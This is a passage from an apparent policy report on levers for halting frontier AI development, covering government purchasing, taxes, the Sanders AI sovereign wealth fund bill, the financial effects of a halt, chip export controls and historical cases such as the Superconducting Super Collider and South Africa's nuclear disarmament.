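Governments supply very little of the money for frontier AI programmes. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic took in nearly $200 million a day in the third quarter of 2026.

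In February 2026, the Trump administration tried something close to a purchasing ban when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. Anthropic's revenue still more than tripled between the first and third quarters. This is a weak test, because one court ruled for Anthropic and another for the government, and both cases are under appeal. But it suggests that a developer with thousands of business customers can do without the government as a customer.

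Public purchasing is more useful for setting conditions. For example, a government could buy only from developers that admit embedded evaluators, and require its contractors to do the same.

Withdrawing funds would also take time to work. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and has since raised about $105 billion. It owed $70.7 billion on computing and infrastructure contracts in the twelve months from 30 September. Even with no revenue, it could probably pay that year's bill about three times over. But its commitments over all years total $900.9 billion, so it depends on rapid growth later.

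Public research money is also small in comparison. The US National Science Foundation spends about $9 billion a year across all fields. Governments that fund AI often want to expand its development. Britain, for instance, launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to support its own AI start-ups, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

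### Taxes, permits and buyouts

A tax on large training runs would have to be enormous to prevent them. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s, which would cost about $210 million at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. A 100% tax would add the same amount again, and Anthropic raised enough in November to pay that 500 times. The tax would also not apply to the experiments that account for most research computing.

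Taxing all use of AI chips would avoid having to separate training from other work, but customers would pay it too. Its effect on capability depends on how much less computing developers buy. If training computation grows by a factor *g* each year and a tax reduces it by a fraction *f*, the tax delays any given level by

ln(1 / (1 − *f*)) / ln(*g*) years.

If computing grows 4.5-fold a year (*g* = 4.5), a tax that cut it by 10% would delay development by about 26 days, and a tax that halved it would do so by 5.5 months. The delay happens only once, so the government would have to keep raising the tax to keep slowing development.

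Withdrawing tax relief would have a smaller effect than the size of the relief suggests. Since 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits in the first year. At the 21% corporate tax rate, this saves them $21 billion in tax on $100 billion of chips. If they had to spread the deduction over five years, they would save the same amount later. With interest at 8%, the delay would cost them about $2.9 billion, in effect making the chips 3% more expensive. Some states also exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, which saves buyers 6.25% of the price in Texas.

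Power connections give regulators more leverage, because refusing one can stop a project however much its owner is willing to pay. A state regulator could connect new data centres only if their tenants met conditions, such as reporting large training runs. This would not affect existing sites, and some owners of new ones would avoid the conditions by installing their own gas turbines.

A government could also buy the developers. The stock market valued Anthropic at around $1.3 trillion in late November, according to Scripps News, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment at $1.25 trillion. Together that is more than a third of what the US government spends in a year, and a buyer would also inherit the companies' computing contracts. Buying them still might not end the work, because the staff could start another company, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. The government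 could more cheaply take over some chip leases and give the computing power to university scientists. A tenth of Anthropic's computing bill for the year would be about $7 billion, nearly as much as the National Science Foundation's entire annual budget.

### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill, the most ambitious of the fiscal proposals, would make each large AI company give half its shares to a public fund. It covers companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales, including chipmakers, data-centre owners and developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations.

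A company would meet the demand by issuing new shares. If it had 100 shares, it would issue 100 more to the fund, and someone who owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. No cash would leave the company, so it could keep training models as before.

Raising money afterwards would be harder, because whenever the company issued new shares it would have to give the fund an equal number. If it sold a 10% stake to new investors, the fund would stay at 50% and the existing private owners would drop from 50% to 40%, instead of to 45% without this rule. Companies would therefore have a reason to borrow instead, or to pay staff in cash rather than shares.

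Another clause could affect funding more. It would give companies with other businesses 90 days to separate their AI work completely, so Google and Meta could no longer pay for frontier models out of advertising profits. Read literally, the clause would also stop Amazon and Google from keeping their stakes in Anthropic, which total 28.4%.

The fund could try to slow development through its votes. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes him as saying the public must be able to "slow it down". A seven-member commission would appoint directors, who could put public safety ahead of profit without fear of a lawsuit. At Anthropic, the fund would also receive half of the founders' special voting shares, cutting the founders' share of the votes from 50.1% to about 25%. But a shareholder with exactly half of a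 company's votes can normally block decisions, not impose them.

The bill also makes a joint pause difficult because it bars the commission from voting in any way that "coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating" competitors' conduct. The commission could try to slow one developer, but rivals could then take the lead, and slowing them all at once might break the law. Congress could fix this by exempting pauses for safety.

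The payments to the public are harder to reconcile with winding down. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. If a halt cut the fund's value by 40%, the payments would also fall by 40%, and many voters would object. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a government that owns shares in AI companies cannot regulate them neutrally, as Leddy reported in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*.

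The source of the cash is also unclear. Paying out 5% of $7 trillion each year would take $350 billion, and the bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell its shares. The commission would probably have to press companies for dividends. Those dividends would take money away from new data centres, so the payments might slow development more than the fund's votes would.

Critics told The Center Square that the bill would drive companies abroad. The bill tries to prevent this by treating a relocated company as American for tax purposes if its old shareholders hold most of the new company's stock, or if its management and significant business stay in the United States. The companies could also challenge the transfer of shares in court, on grounds that overlap with the law on compensation. In June, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026)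 described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The incoming Democratic Congress could pass it but could not override a veto.

President Trump has discussed a voluntary alternative in which AI companies would donate shares. Industry sources suggested stakes of 1% to 5%, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026). According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion and would give the government a reason to help the company grow. A stake that small would give the government hardly any control, so it would do even less than the Sanders bill to wind down capability programmes.

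### What a sudden halt would cost suppliers, lenders and savers

If the law stopped training but let developers keep serving customers, Anthropic would not run out of money immediately. Its annualised revenue of $81 billion exceeds the $70.7 billion it owes for computing within the year. The remainder would not cover staff and partners, but its reserves could make up the shortfall. However, more than $800 billion of its commitments fall due later, and Anthropic made those commitments expecting to sell better models.

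Suppliers would suffer first, because developers would stop ordering chips and buildings. Amazon's cloud business had $578 billion in unfilled customer orders in late 2026, and Anthropic alone has committed to spend $110 billion there. The Congressional Research Service cites a projection of nearly $600 billion for AI investment in the United States in 2026, about 2% of the economy. The loss to American output would be smaller than that, since much of the money buys imported chips.

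Lenders would be affected next. If Anthropic stopped paying rent on its chips, the company that owns them could not repay its loans, and Broadcom would have to honour its guarantee. If a halt affected several developers at once, lenders would be left with chips nobody wanted at the old price. Lenders that had agreed to be repaid after others would lose the most.

Ordinary savers are exposed through index funds, which buy every company in a stock-market index. Eight technology companies make up more than 40% of the S&P 500's value, according to the Congressional Research Service. If their shares fell by 30% and nothing else changed, a saver with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund would lose about $12,000. A pension plan with half its money in the fund would lose 6%. The research firm Intropic expects that by the end of the year index funds will buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered, according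 to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

The fall in AI shares in late 2026 cannot show how markets would react to a halt to frontier AI programmes, because the two reports cited here do not separate the effect of politics from other causes. On 20 November the S&P 500 dropped 3.7%, to more than 10% below its October peak, and Nvidia dropped 14%. The New Indian Express' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year* attributes the slide to high valuations, heavy spending, election victories by candidates who want to slow data-centre construction and the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Head Topics' *S&P 500 enters correction as AI stock sell-off deepens* adds an expected rise in interest rates.

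A government could soften the shock by announcing a halt well in advance and letting nearly finished buildings open for other uses. It might also have to rescue some lenders. The Sanders bill would forbid using its fund to save an AI company.

### Four programmes that lost public money

In October 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction near Waxahachie, Texas. The estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion in 1987 to over $11 billion, and the government had already spent about $2 billion. Workers had dug about 23 of the planned 87 kilometres of tunnel. The laboratory employed about 2,000 people, and Congress set aside $640 million to close it.

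Congress was paying for nearly all of the Texas collider, so one vote could end it. Some of the physicists went into finance. Others joined the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, to which the United States agreed in 1997 to contribute $531 million. Scientists there discovered the Higgs boson, one of the Texas collider's main targets, in 2012. The Texas project was never revived, and the field lost a machine designed for nearly three times the energy of CERN's. The research it was meant to do continued in Europe about a decade later than planned.

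**Apollo.** NASA received about 4.4% of federal spending in 1966 and about 1% by the mid-1970s. Its workforce, mostly employed by contractors, fell from about 411,000 in 1965 to under 200,000 in 1970. Much of the decline came before the first Moon landing in July 1969, because designing the rockets and spacecraft no longer took so many people. In 1970 NASA cancelled the last three planned landings.

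Leftover Apollo equipment launched the American space station Skylab in 1973, and many of the remaining staff moved to the space shuttle. Nobody walked on the Moon again in the half-century after 1972. In 2013 NASA engineers took apart an old F-1 Moon rocket engine and test-fired one of its components to help them design a new rocket. The drawings had survived but lacked many changes that workers had made by hand. Ending Apollo therefore lengthened breakout time considerably, which suggests that dispersing teams and production lines can matter more than destroying plans. Frontier AI depends less on production lines, and its methods and weights are much easier to store.

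In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council, the main public funder of university AI research, published a survey by the mathematician James Lighthill. He thought work on automation and on the brain was worthwhile but harshly criticised the attempt to link them through general-purpose robots. He argued that programs that handled toy problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities grew too fast. The council cut its support, and the field shrank to a few universities.

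British AI research was a tiny field with almost no commercial income, so the Lighthill report could do a lot of damage. Some researchers left, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had studied at Edinburgh and moved to California in 1978 after having trouble finding funding in Britain. He later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, the approach behind today's frontier models. British funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, which spent £350 million over about five years on computing research, including AI. The government acted more out of alarm at a large Japanese programme than because it had changed its mind about Lighthill's arguments. A government that cut AI funding today could also reverse the cut in response to a rival's progress.

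**American defence in the 1990s.** US military spending fell by about a third, after inflation, between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, and private defence jobs fell from about 3.7 million to about 2.2 million. The Technology Reinvestment Project, launched in 1993, helped companies develop products with both military and civilian uses. Its first competition attracted some 2,800 proposals for about $470 million in funding, which was under 0.2% of the annual defence budget. The project could therefore have employed only a small fraction of the people who lost their jobs. Congress ended it within a few years.

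Most of the adjustment happened without the project. Workers found other jobs in a growing economy, many at lower pay, while their former employers merged or looked for foreign buyers. By the Pentagon's count, the number of major aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 in the early 1990s to five by 2022. Spending rose again after the attacks of September 2001, and much of the new money went to the surviving companies.

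### Would a market downturn be enough?

Some people expect investors to curb frontier AI development even though politicians have not. If AI shares collapsed, developers could no longer sell stock at high prices, lenders would demand more interest, and frontier training would become unaffordable. Dario Amodei gave this view some support early in 2026, when he said that a company that bought computing power for tenfold annual growth would go bankrupt if it grew only fivefold.

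A moderate fall in the stock market did not stop Anthropic from raising money. It completed the largest share sale in history while the Nasdaq was down more than 11% from early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The spending forecasts from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft date from October, so they don't show whether the November fall will change those companies' plans.

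Even a complete stop in lending would leave the richest companies a lot to spend. LaC News24 cites a Bank of America estimate that they will make $1,163 billion of capital investments in 2027, about $163 billion more than their own cash would cover. Without borrowing, they would have to cut that by only 14%, to about $1,000 billion, which is still far more than in 2026. That figure is optimistic, because their cash would shrink if AI customers left too. But Google and Meta could pay for frontier training from advertising revenue alone.

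Building can also continue after a crash because the money is already committed. British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, yet the network more than doubled in length. Many investors had bought shares in instalments, and the companies could legally demand the remaining payments. Anthropic's long-term computing contracts could similarly keep new data centres in business even when their main tenant is in trouble.

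A severe downturn would probably slow frontier AI and close some developers, but not end it. Developers that depend on outside investors would fail first, and Amazon, Google or Microsoft could buy their models cheaply and hire their staff. The American defence industry consolidated in a similar way when its budgets fell. A downturn also wouldn't make the surviving companies more careful, and those short of money might cut safety research before products.

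Concentration would make a negotiated halt easier in one way, because fewer developers would have to agree. In the assurance game described earlier, a developer with one rival can pause with less confidence in that rival than it would need in each of four. But a single rival would be richer than any developer today, and neither company would need investors' permission to continue.

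## Exports: selling abroad, relocating abroad and export controls

American arms makers that lost domestic orders in the 1990s looked for buyers abroad, and AI companies could do the same after a halt. A company can sell existing models, chips or computing services to foreign buyers or move its capability work to another country, and a government can restrict either. A company that sells an existing model abroad can still comply with a halt on training, but moving the training abroad defeats the halt.

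### How exports replace lost orders

If a share *x* of an industry's sales already goes abroad and domestic orders fall by a fraction *d*, total sales stay level only if exports grow by a factor of

1 + *d*(1 − *x*)/*x*.

The share *x* is the industry's export orientation. If domestic orders fall by 60%, an industry that exports 20% of its output has to raise exports to 3.4 times their previous level to keep total output constant, while one that exports 60% has to raise them to only 1.4 times. Foreign buyers usually want what a factory already makes, so exports help conversion only if the owner spends the profits on converting the factory.

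### South Africa's arms industry after apartheid

South Africa's apartheid government built a large arms industry because other countries refused to sell it weapons. The United Nations made its arms embargo against South Africa mandatory in 1977. The country's arms production, in 1985 prices, rose from 184 million rand in 1970 to 1,705 million in 1980 and 2,056 million in 1989, according to Botha's *South Africa’s Defence Industry* (2003). The state company Armscor bought and made weapons, and employed over 30,000 people by the late 1980s, according to Dunne's *The making of arms in South Africa* (2006).

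Demand then collapsed. South Africa withdrew from Namibia and Angola in 1989, and over the next decade its military budget fell by roughly half after inflation, with weapons purchases falling faster. In 1992 the cabinet left Armscor to buy weapons and moved most of its factories, with more than 15,500 employees, to a new state company, Denel.

Denel cut staff and looked for customers abroad, especially after the UN lifted the embargo in May 1994. It was one of the largest recipients of a government subsidy for exporters, and by 1997 it had more than 35 joint ventures, mostly with foreign arms companies. Many of these involved the Rooivalk attack helicopter. No foreign country ever bought one, and the South African air force took only 12.

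Civilian products rose from 21% of Denel's business in 1992 to 37% in 1996, but total sales fell by about 5% a year after inflation. If total sales were 100 in 1992, they would have been 81 in 1996, with civilian sales rising from 21 to 30 and military sales falling from 79 to 51. The growth in civilian sales would therefore have made up for only about a third of the fall in military sales.

Only one division, Houwteq, tried to convert completely, by switching from military to civilian satellites. It found no partners, and the satellite programme ended in October 1994. The divisions that moved successfully to civilian markets sold information technology and managed property, so they had little equipment to adapt.

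Batchelor and Willett concluded in *Disarmament and Defence Industrial Adjustment in South Africa* (1998) that money and people do not move to civilian work automatically when a defence budget falls. South Africa had no clear policy for moving them, and its new government defended arms exports. In 1999 the government ordered foreign weapons worth about 30 billion rand, on condition that the sellers give work to South African firms. Dunne calls these arrangements a substantial lifeline for the arms industry.

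Exports and foreign partners therefore preserved part of the original capacity, but not a healthy industry. Matthews and Koh describe a long decline after 1994, which corruption and mismanagement made worse. One of the stronger survivors is Denel's former ammunition business, which exports most of its output. The German company Rheinmetall bought a 51% stake in it in 2008.

### The abandoned space launcher

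Houwteq had also been developing rockets to launch satellites. The largest, the RSA-4, could have carried a 700-kilogram warhead anywhere on Earth, according to Astronautix. Houwteq printed a brochure offering it to commercial satellite companies, but the United States wanted the programme stopped.

FAS dates South Africa's agreement to stop to 1993, while NTI (2011) records a formal agreement with the United States on 4 October 1994. Denel filled in the pits where it had cast large rocket engines and demolished its large X-ray equipment. The engine test site at Rooi Els became a nature reserve, and the US State Department set aside $500,000 to remove its buildings. South Africa kept its Overberg test range for foreign customers.

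In return, South Africa joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that limits the spread of long-range missiles, in September 1995. The Wisconsin Project's *South Africa Gives Up Nukes and Missiles; Now Gets High-Tech Imports* describes the benefit as access to the high-tech and military markets of industrialised countries. Access to trade may also help explain why the country gave up its nuclear weapons. Trade was a reward for ending the launcher programme rather than a way to sustain it, but the launcher had no buyers.

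### Russia's fighter plants

The Russian government cut its weapons orders by about two-thirds in 1992. Mikhail Malei, President Yeltsin's adviser on conversion, wanted arms exports to pay for moving the industry to civilian work, which he expected to cost $150 billion over 15 years, or $10 billion a year. Russia's arms exports brought in only about $2 billion to $3.5 billion in most years of the 1990s. Even if the factories had spent all of that on conversion, it would have covered at most about a third of the cost. Employment in the defence industry fell from more than five million to about two million by the end of the decade.

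Exports saved some Russian factories, mainly those with a product that foreign air forces already wanted. China bought Su-27 fighters from 1992 and in 1996 paid for the right to assemble 200 more. India ordered 40 Su-30s the same year. These orders kept plants at Komsomolsk and Irkutsk going while Russia's own air force bought almost no new fighters. India also funded an improved version, the Su-30MKI, and the Russian air force ordered a variant of it in 2012.

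In both countries, exports did more to preserve the original capacity than to ease conversion. Russia's exports also created a competitor, as China stopped assembling Su-27s after about 100 and built its own version.

### Living on sales of current models

Unlike Denel, which lost its main customer, a frontier developer under a training ban would keep its customers and lose only its next product. It could also sell to foreign customers over the internet without sending its model weights abroad.

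Serving paying customers accounts for at most 27% of Anthropic's computing bill. If the company also served customers with the computing it uses for its own work, which makes up 66% of the bill, it could serve about 3.4 times as many (93/27). Prices could then fall to 29% of their old level before revenue dropped below its old level, which would take about 21 months if prices halved every year. This assumes that Anthropic could find all those customers, many of whom would have to be abroad.

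Export revenue from frozen models would depend heavily on whether foreign developers stopped too. If they carried on, free, openly released models would soon be just as good as the frozen ones. A developer could still charge for security, support and reliability, but probably not at today's prices. A worldwide halt would preserve the value of current models for much longer. Either way, exports would probably not provide the growth Anthropic needs to meet its computing commitments, which equal about 11 years of its current revenue.

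Foreign sales would also keep the chips, staff and weights together, so the developer could resume training quickly. Buyers would press for improvements, as India did. Fine-tuning a large model for a foreign customer would break the Sanders–Casar pause.

Chipmakers resemble Denel more closely, because a halt would take away much of their domestic demand. If they exported 30% of their AI chips and domestic orders fell by 40%, exports would have to almost double to make up for the loss (1 + 0.4 × 0.7/0.3 = 1.93). If those chips went to countries that were still training, the halt would move capability work abroad instead of reducing it.

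### The American AI Exports Program

The US government already promotes AI exports. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to help American companies sell full AI packages abroad, and the department opened applications in April 2026. A full package has five layers: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications for particular industries. Chosen groups get priority review of export licences and easier access to federal finance, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*.

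On 16 November the department announced the first 33 groups in the program, now renamed the American SI Exports Program ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). The list has 19 lead companies, including Microsoft and IBM, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Selected groups get government support but no contract. A second route opened on 30 November for groups that want help with a single deal, and these groups need not offer every layer.

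The programme's effect on sales is unclear. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June, in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, that the programme could become a way of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. A government that wanted a halt could still use it, for example by offering priority licences only to developers that stay below a training limit.

### Moving the work abroad

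If the United States alone ordered a halt, a developer might try to continue in Canada, Britain, the United Arab Emirates or Southeast Asia. Some parts of its programme could move abroad much faster than others. The times below are rough estimates.

| Input | Time to move | Main obstacle in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and code | Hours | No licence rule specific to model weights |
| Money | Days | Investment limits that cover only China and a few other countries |
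| Staff | Weeks to months | Visas, families and unvested shares |
| Rented computing abroad | Weeks, if any is free | Shortage of chips |
| The developer's own chips | Months | Export licences for some countries, and lenders' conditions |
| Data centres and power | One to several years | The developer has to build new ones |

A two-terabyte set of model weights takes about 27 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that the government would normally have refused these licences for all but 18 friendly countries, including Canada and Britain. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

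The same rule would have required the largest cloud companies to keep at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, and to put no more than 7% in any one other country, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). A company with a million chips could still have put 70,000 in one country, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 41 days. The rule would therefore not have stopped a developer from moving its largest training run abroad.

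Current rules are stricter for foreign companies than for American ones. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts recipients with American headquarters if the supplier reports monthly. An American developer can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. An American developer that moved its headquarters abroad to escape a halt would lose the exemption.

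Chip export controls are the United States' strongest means of restraining a developer that moves abroad. American rules can cover chips made in Taiwan if their manufacture depends on American technology, so the United States could block sales of new chips to any country that hosted banned training. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) contains a clause that would deny chips to countries without comparable AI laws. The developer could keep using chips already abroad, but it would fall behind as they aged. Developers could therefore escape an American halt most easily in the first year or two, before a shortage of new chips began to matter.

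### Chip controls in late 2026

Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has considered sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of normally refusing them. Sellers must show that the American market has enough chips, and must have each product tested in the United States, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

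Companies asked to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the US government approved about 879,000 (26%), as The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported. Alibaba's share was 75,000 H200s. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 sales to China, according to Lau and colleagues.

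Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could still rent them in other countries. The Commerce Department tried to close this route with a rule released on 16 November, which took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies from China and 21 other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips would take nearly 13 months to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations.

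The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. Operators whose data centres serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Linked data centres count as one site, so a Chinese developer could not lawfully split a large run among many small data centres. But the operator of each data centre would see only that centre's part of the run, and might not notice that it belonged to a larger one.

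The rule had some immediate effect. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. But the rule might not survive a lawsuit. The department had previously said that renting out computing power was a service outside its export rules, and Congress has not passed a bill that would have given it clear authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

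US officials have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, since 2024 over suspicions that it diverted Nvidia chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, so their suppliers need a licence, which the department will probably refuse. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, objected that the listing would have little effect because it did not cover chips made abroad with American technology, according to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026).

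**Three bills.** The scandal helped three bills that members of both parties want to attach to the annual defence authorisation act:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access to them.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have location tracking or a similar safeguard.
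- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, and would apply American controls to allied suppliers if talks with their governments failed.

Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December, leaders of both houses and the last committee chairman whose consent was needed had agreed to include all three bills in the annual defence act. Negotiators softened one part of the MATCH Act to let companies service machines already in China if they get permission. The bills were not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for decades.

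### Do controls make a slowdown affordable?

Dario Amodei supports all three bills. As thezvi summarises his argument, the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to afford reasonable precautions. If the lead is *L* months and controls slow the rival to a fraction *r* of its normal pace, the United States can stop for

*P* = *L*/*r* months

before the rival catches up. With a lead of nine months, a rival at full speed catches up in nine months, and one at half speed takes 18. Controls that halved China's pace would therefore double the length of pause that Washington could afford.

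Opponents reply that controls lead rivals to develop alternatives to American products. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, recalls that in 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American rules. The article says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

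South Africa's experience supports both sides, since it suggests that an embargo can create a foreign industry and still keep it behind in the products that are hardest to make. The country's arms production grew ninefold in the decade when the embargo became mandatory, though its wars also created demand. Yet Botha notes that it could not make a modern combat aircraft and had to import many electronic parts.

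The Huawei figures don't show that controls caused the growth, since China also wants its own chip industry for other reasons. The figures also count chips without measuring their computing power. None of the H200s that Washington approved had reached China by May, so loosening controls may not win back Chinese buyers.

Suppose, using invented figures, that controls halve China's pace of AI progress for three years, after which its own chip industry lets it progress 20% faster than it would have without them. For the first ten and a half years, China would be behind where it would have been without controls, and after that it would be ahead. Under these assumptions, controls would help the United States through a pause of a year or two but work against it in a halt lasting until 2040.

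## When a change of government ends a programme, and whether the end lasts

A halt to frontier AI lasting until 2040 would have to survive at least three American presidential elections, in 2028, 2032 and 2036. If each election had a 10% chance of producing a president who cancelled the halt, the halt would have a 73% chance of surviving all three (0.9³). At 20%, the chance would be 51%. But a change of government can also end a programme. Around 1990, new governments in South Africa, Argentina and Brazil ended programmes that had produced nuclear weapons or could have led to them. No later government in these countries is known to have resumed that work.

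### Why South Africa gave up its bombs

South Africa began research on nuclear explosives in 1971, officially for mining and construction, and by 1978 it had a plan for using them as a deterrent. In the first stage, the government would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons. If Soviet-backed Cuban forces in Angola threatened its territory, it might privately tell the United States about them. If nobody intervened, it might announce the weapons or test one underground. According to Stumpf (1995), who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that oversaw the weapons' dismantling, the plan never got past the first stage.

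F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon ordered a study of how to dismantle South Africa's nuclear weapons. The threat that had justified them was fading. Cuba, which had kept up to 50,000 soldiers in Angola, had agreed in December 1988 to withdraw them, and Namibia was about to become independent. Stumpf wrote that the weapons were now superfluous and could become a liability. South Africa also stood to benefit from joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows only five countries to have nuclear weapons, because joining would show other governments that it was reforming. NTI says that the government was isolated from the world economy and expected to gain more by giving up the programme than by keeping it.

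People still dispute whether South Africa also gave up its nuclear weapons to keep them from the African National Congress (ANC). De Klerk's party was about to negotiate an end to apartheid with the ANC, which was likely to win a free election. The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* suggests that the prospect of an ANC government with nuclear weapons may have worried the regime, though de Klerk denied it. According to South African History Online, officials also destroyed an estimated 12,000 documents, which some people later saw as an attempt to stop the next government from rebuilding the weapons. This doesn't settle the question, since a government that only wanted to stop bomb designs from spreading would have done the same.

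### Dismantling first, disclosure later

South Africa had six finished devices and the uranium core for a seventh. De Klerk kept the dismantling as secret as the weapons had been. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, later pieced together what happened. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) and Stumpf give these dates:

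- **1 February 1990:** The plant that made the weapons uranium closed.
- **26 February 1990:** De Klerk ordered the dismantling in writing.
- **July 1990:** Work on the first device began, with a retired academic as independent auditor.
- **10 July 1991:** South Africa joined the NPT.
- **6 September 1991:** The last weapons uranium left the bomb factory, ten days before South Africa agreed to inspections.
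- **17–23 March 1993:** Officials destroyed most of the remaining secret documents.
- **24 March 1993:** De Klerk told parliament about the programme.

The NPT applies only from the day a country joins, so South Africa had no legal duty to disclose weapons it had already dismantled. Inspectors arrived in November 1991 and worked for 16 months before de Klerk announced that the weapons had existed. Halfway through that period, the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported no evidence that the country's declaration was incomplete.

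The inspectors had visited the test site in the Kalahari Desert, where they saw a corrugated metal building that their hosts described as an air force store and workshop. Stumpf later wrote that South Africa had built a corrugated iron shed over one of its two test shafts after reopening the site in 1987. This was almost certainly the building the inspectors saw. They found no sign of a nuclear test, and none had taken place. South Africa had declared its uranium accurately while hiding what it had been for, and an AI developer could likewise declare its chips accurately while hiding what they had been for.

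### How inspectors checked the uranium

To find out whether South Africa had hidden any weapons uranium, the inspectors compared what went into the enrichment plant with what came out. For uranium-235,

feed = enriched product + depleted waste + losses.

The two sides did not match in 1992. Stumpf explained that the waste, in more than 270 cylinders, contained far more uranium-235 than the weapons material did, and that nobody had measured the waste carefully because it was worth so little. If the cylinders held 2,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and the measurements were accurate to within 3%, the uncertainty would be 60 kilograms, more than enough for one bomb.

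The inspectors therefore examined thousands of operating records, including records of the plant's electricity use since 1980, to work out how much the plant could have produced. By September 1993, after 22 missions and more than 150 inspections of individual sites, the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount was right. The IAEA was lucky that the records went back to the mid-1970s, because its rules required plants to keep them for only five years.

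The check was weaker in other areas. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium the weapons programme used, or how workers had taken apart the first device. For the remaining parts, the inspectors counted an item as destroyed if restoring it would take longer or cost more than making a new one. They applied a similar test to the two shafts, which workers filled with sand and reinforced concrete in July 1993 while inspectors watched.

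This test would be too weak for AI model weights, since a deleted model would pass it even if its developer still had the code and data to train it again.

### What South Africa kept

South Africa kept its weapons uranium under IAEA inspection. Outside estimates put the stock at about 220 kilograms, enough for roughly four bombs of the old design, and the government has resisted American requests to give it up. According to Green Left's *ANC demands full truth on nuclear weapons*, the ANC responded to de Klerk's announcement by demanding to know what had happened to "every gram". The ANC came to power a year later and also kept the uranium.

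The staff of South Africa's nuclear weapons programme still knew how to build a bomb, and in the early 1990s a group of dismissed employees threatened to reveal secrets unless they received more severance pay. A law of August 1993 made it a crime for South African citizens to help develop nuclear weapons, at home or abroad. In 2004 police found parts of a uranium enrichment plant meant for Libya at a factory near Johannesburg. One of the engineers involved, Gerhard Wisser, had also supplied South Africa's own enrichment programme. He pleaded guilty in 2007 and received a suspended sentence.

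The programme has nevertheless stayed closed, mainly because the next government wanted it closed. The ANC opposed its predecessor on almost everything else, but it made disarmament part of its foreign policy and in 2019 ratified a treaty banning all nuclear weapons.

### Argentina and Brazil open their plants to each other

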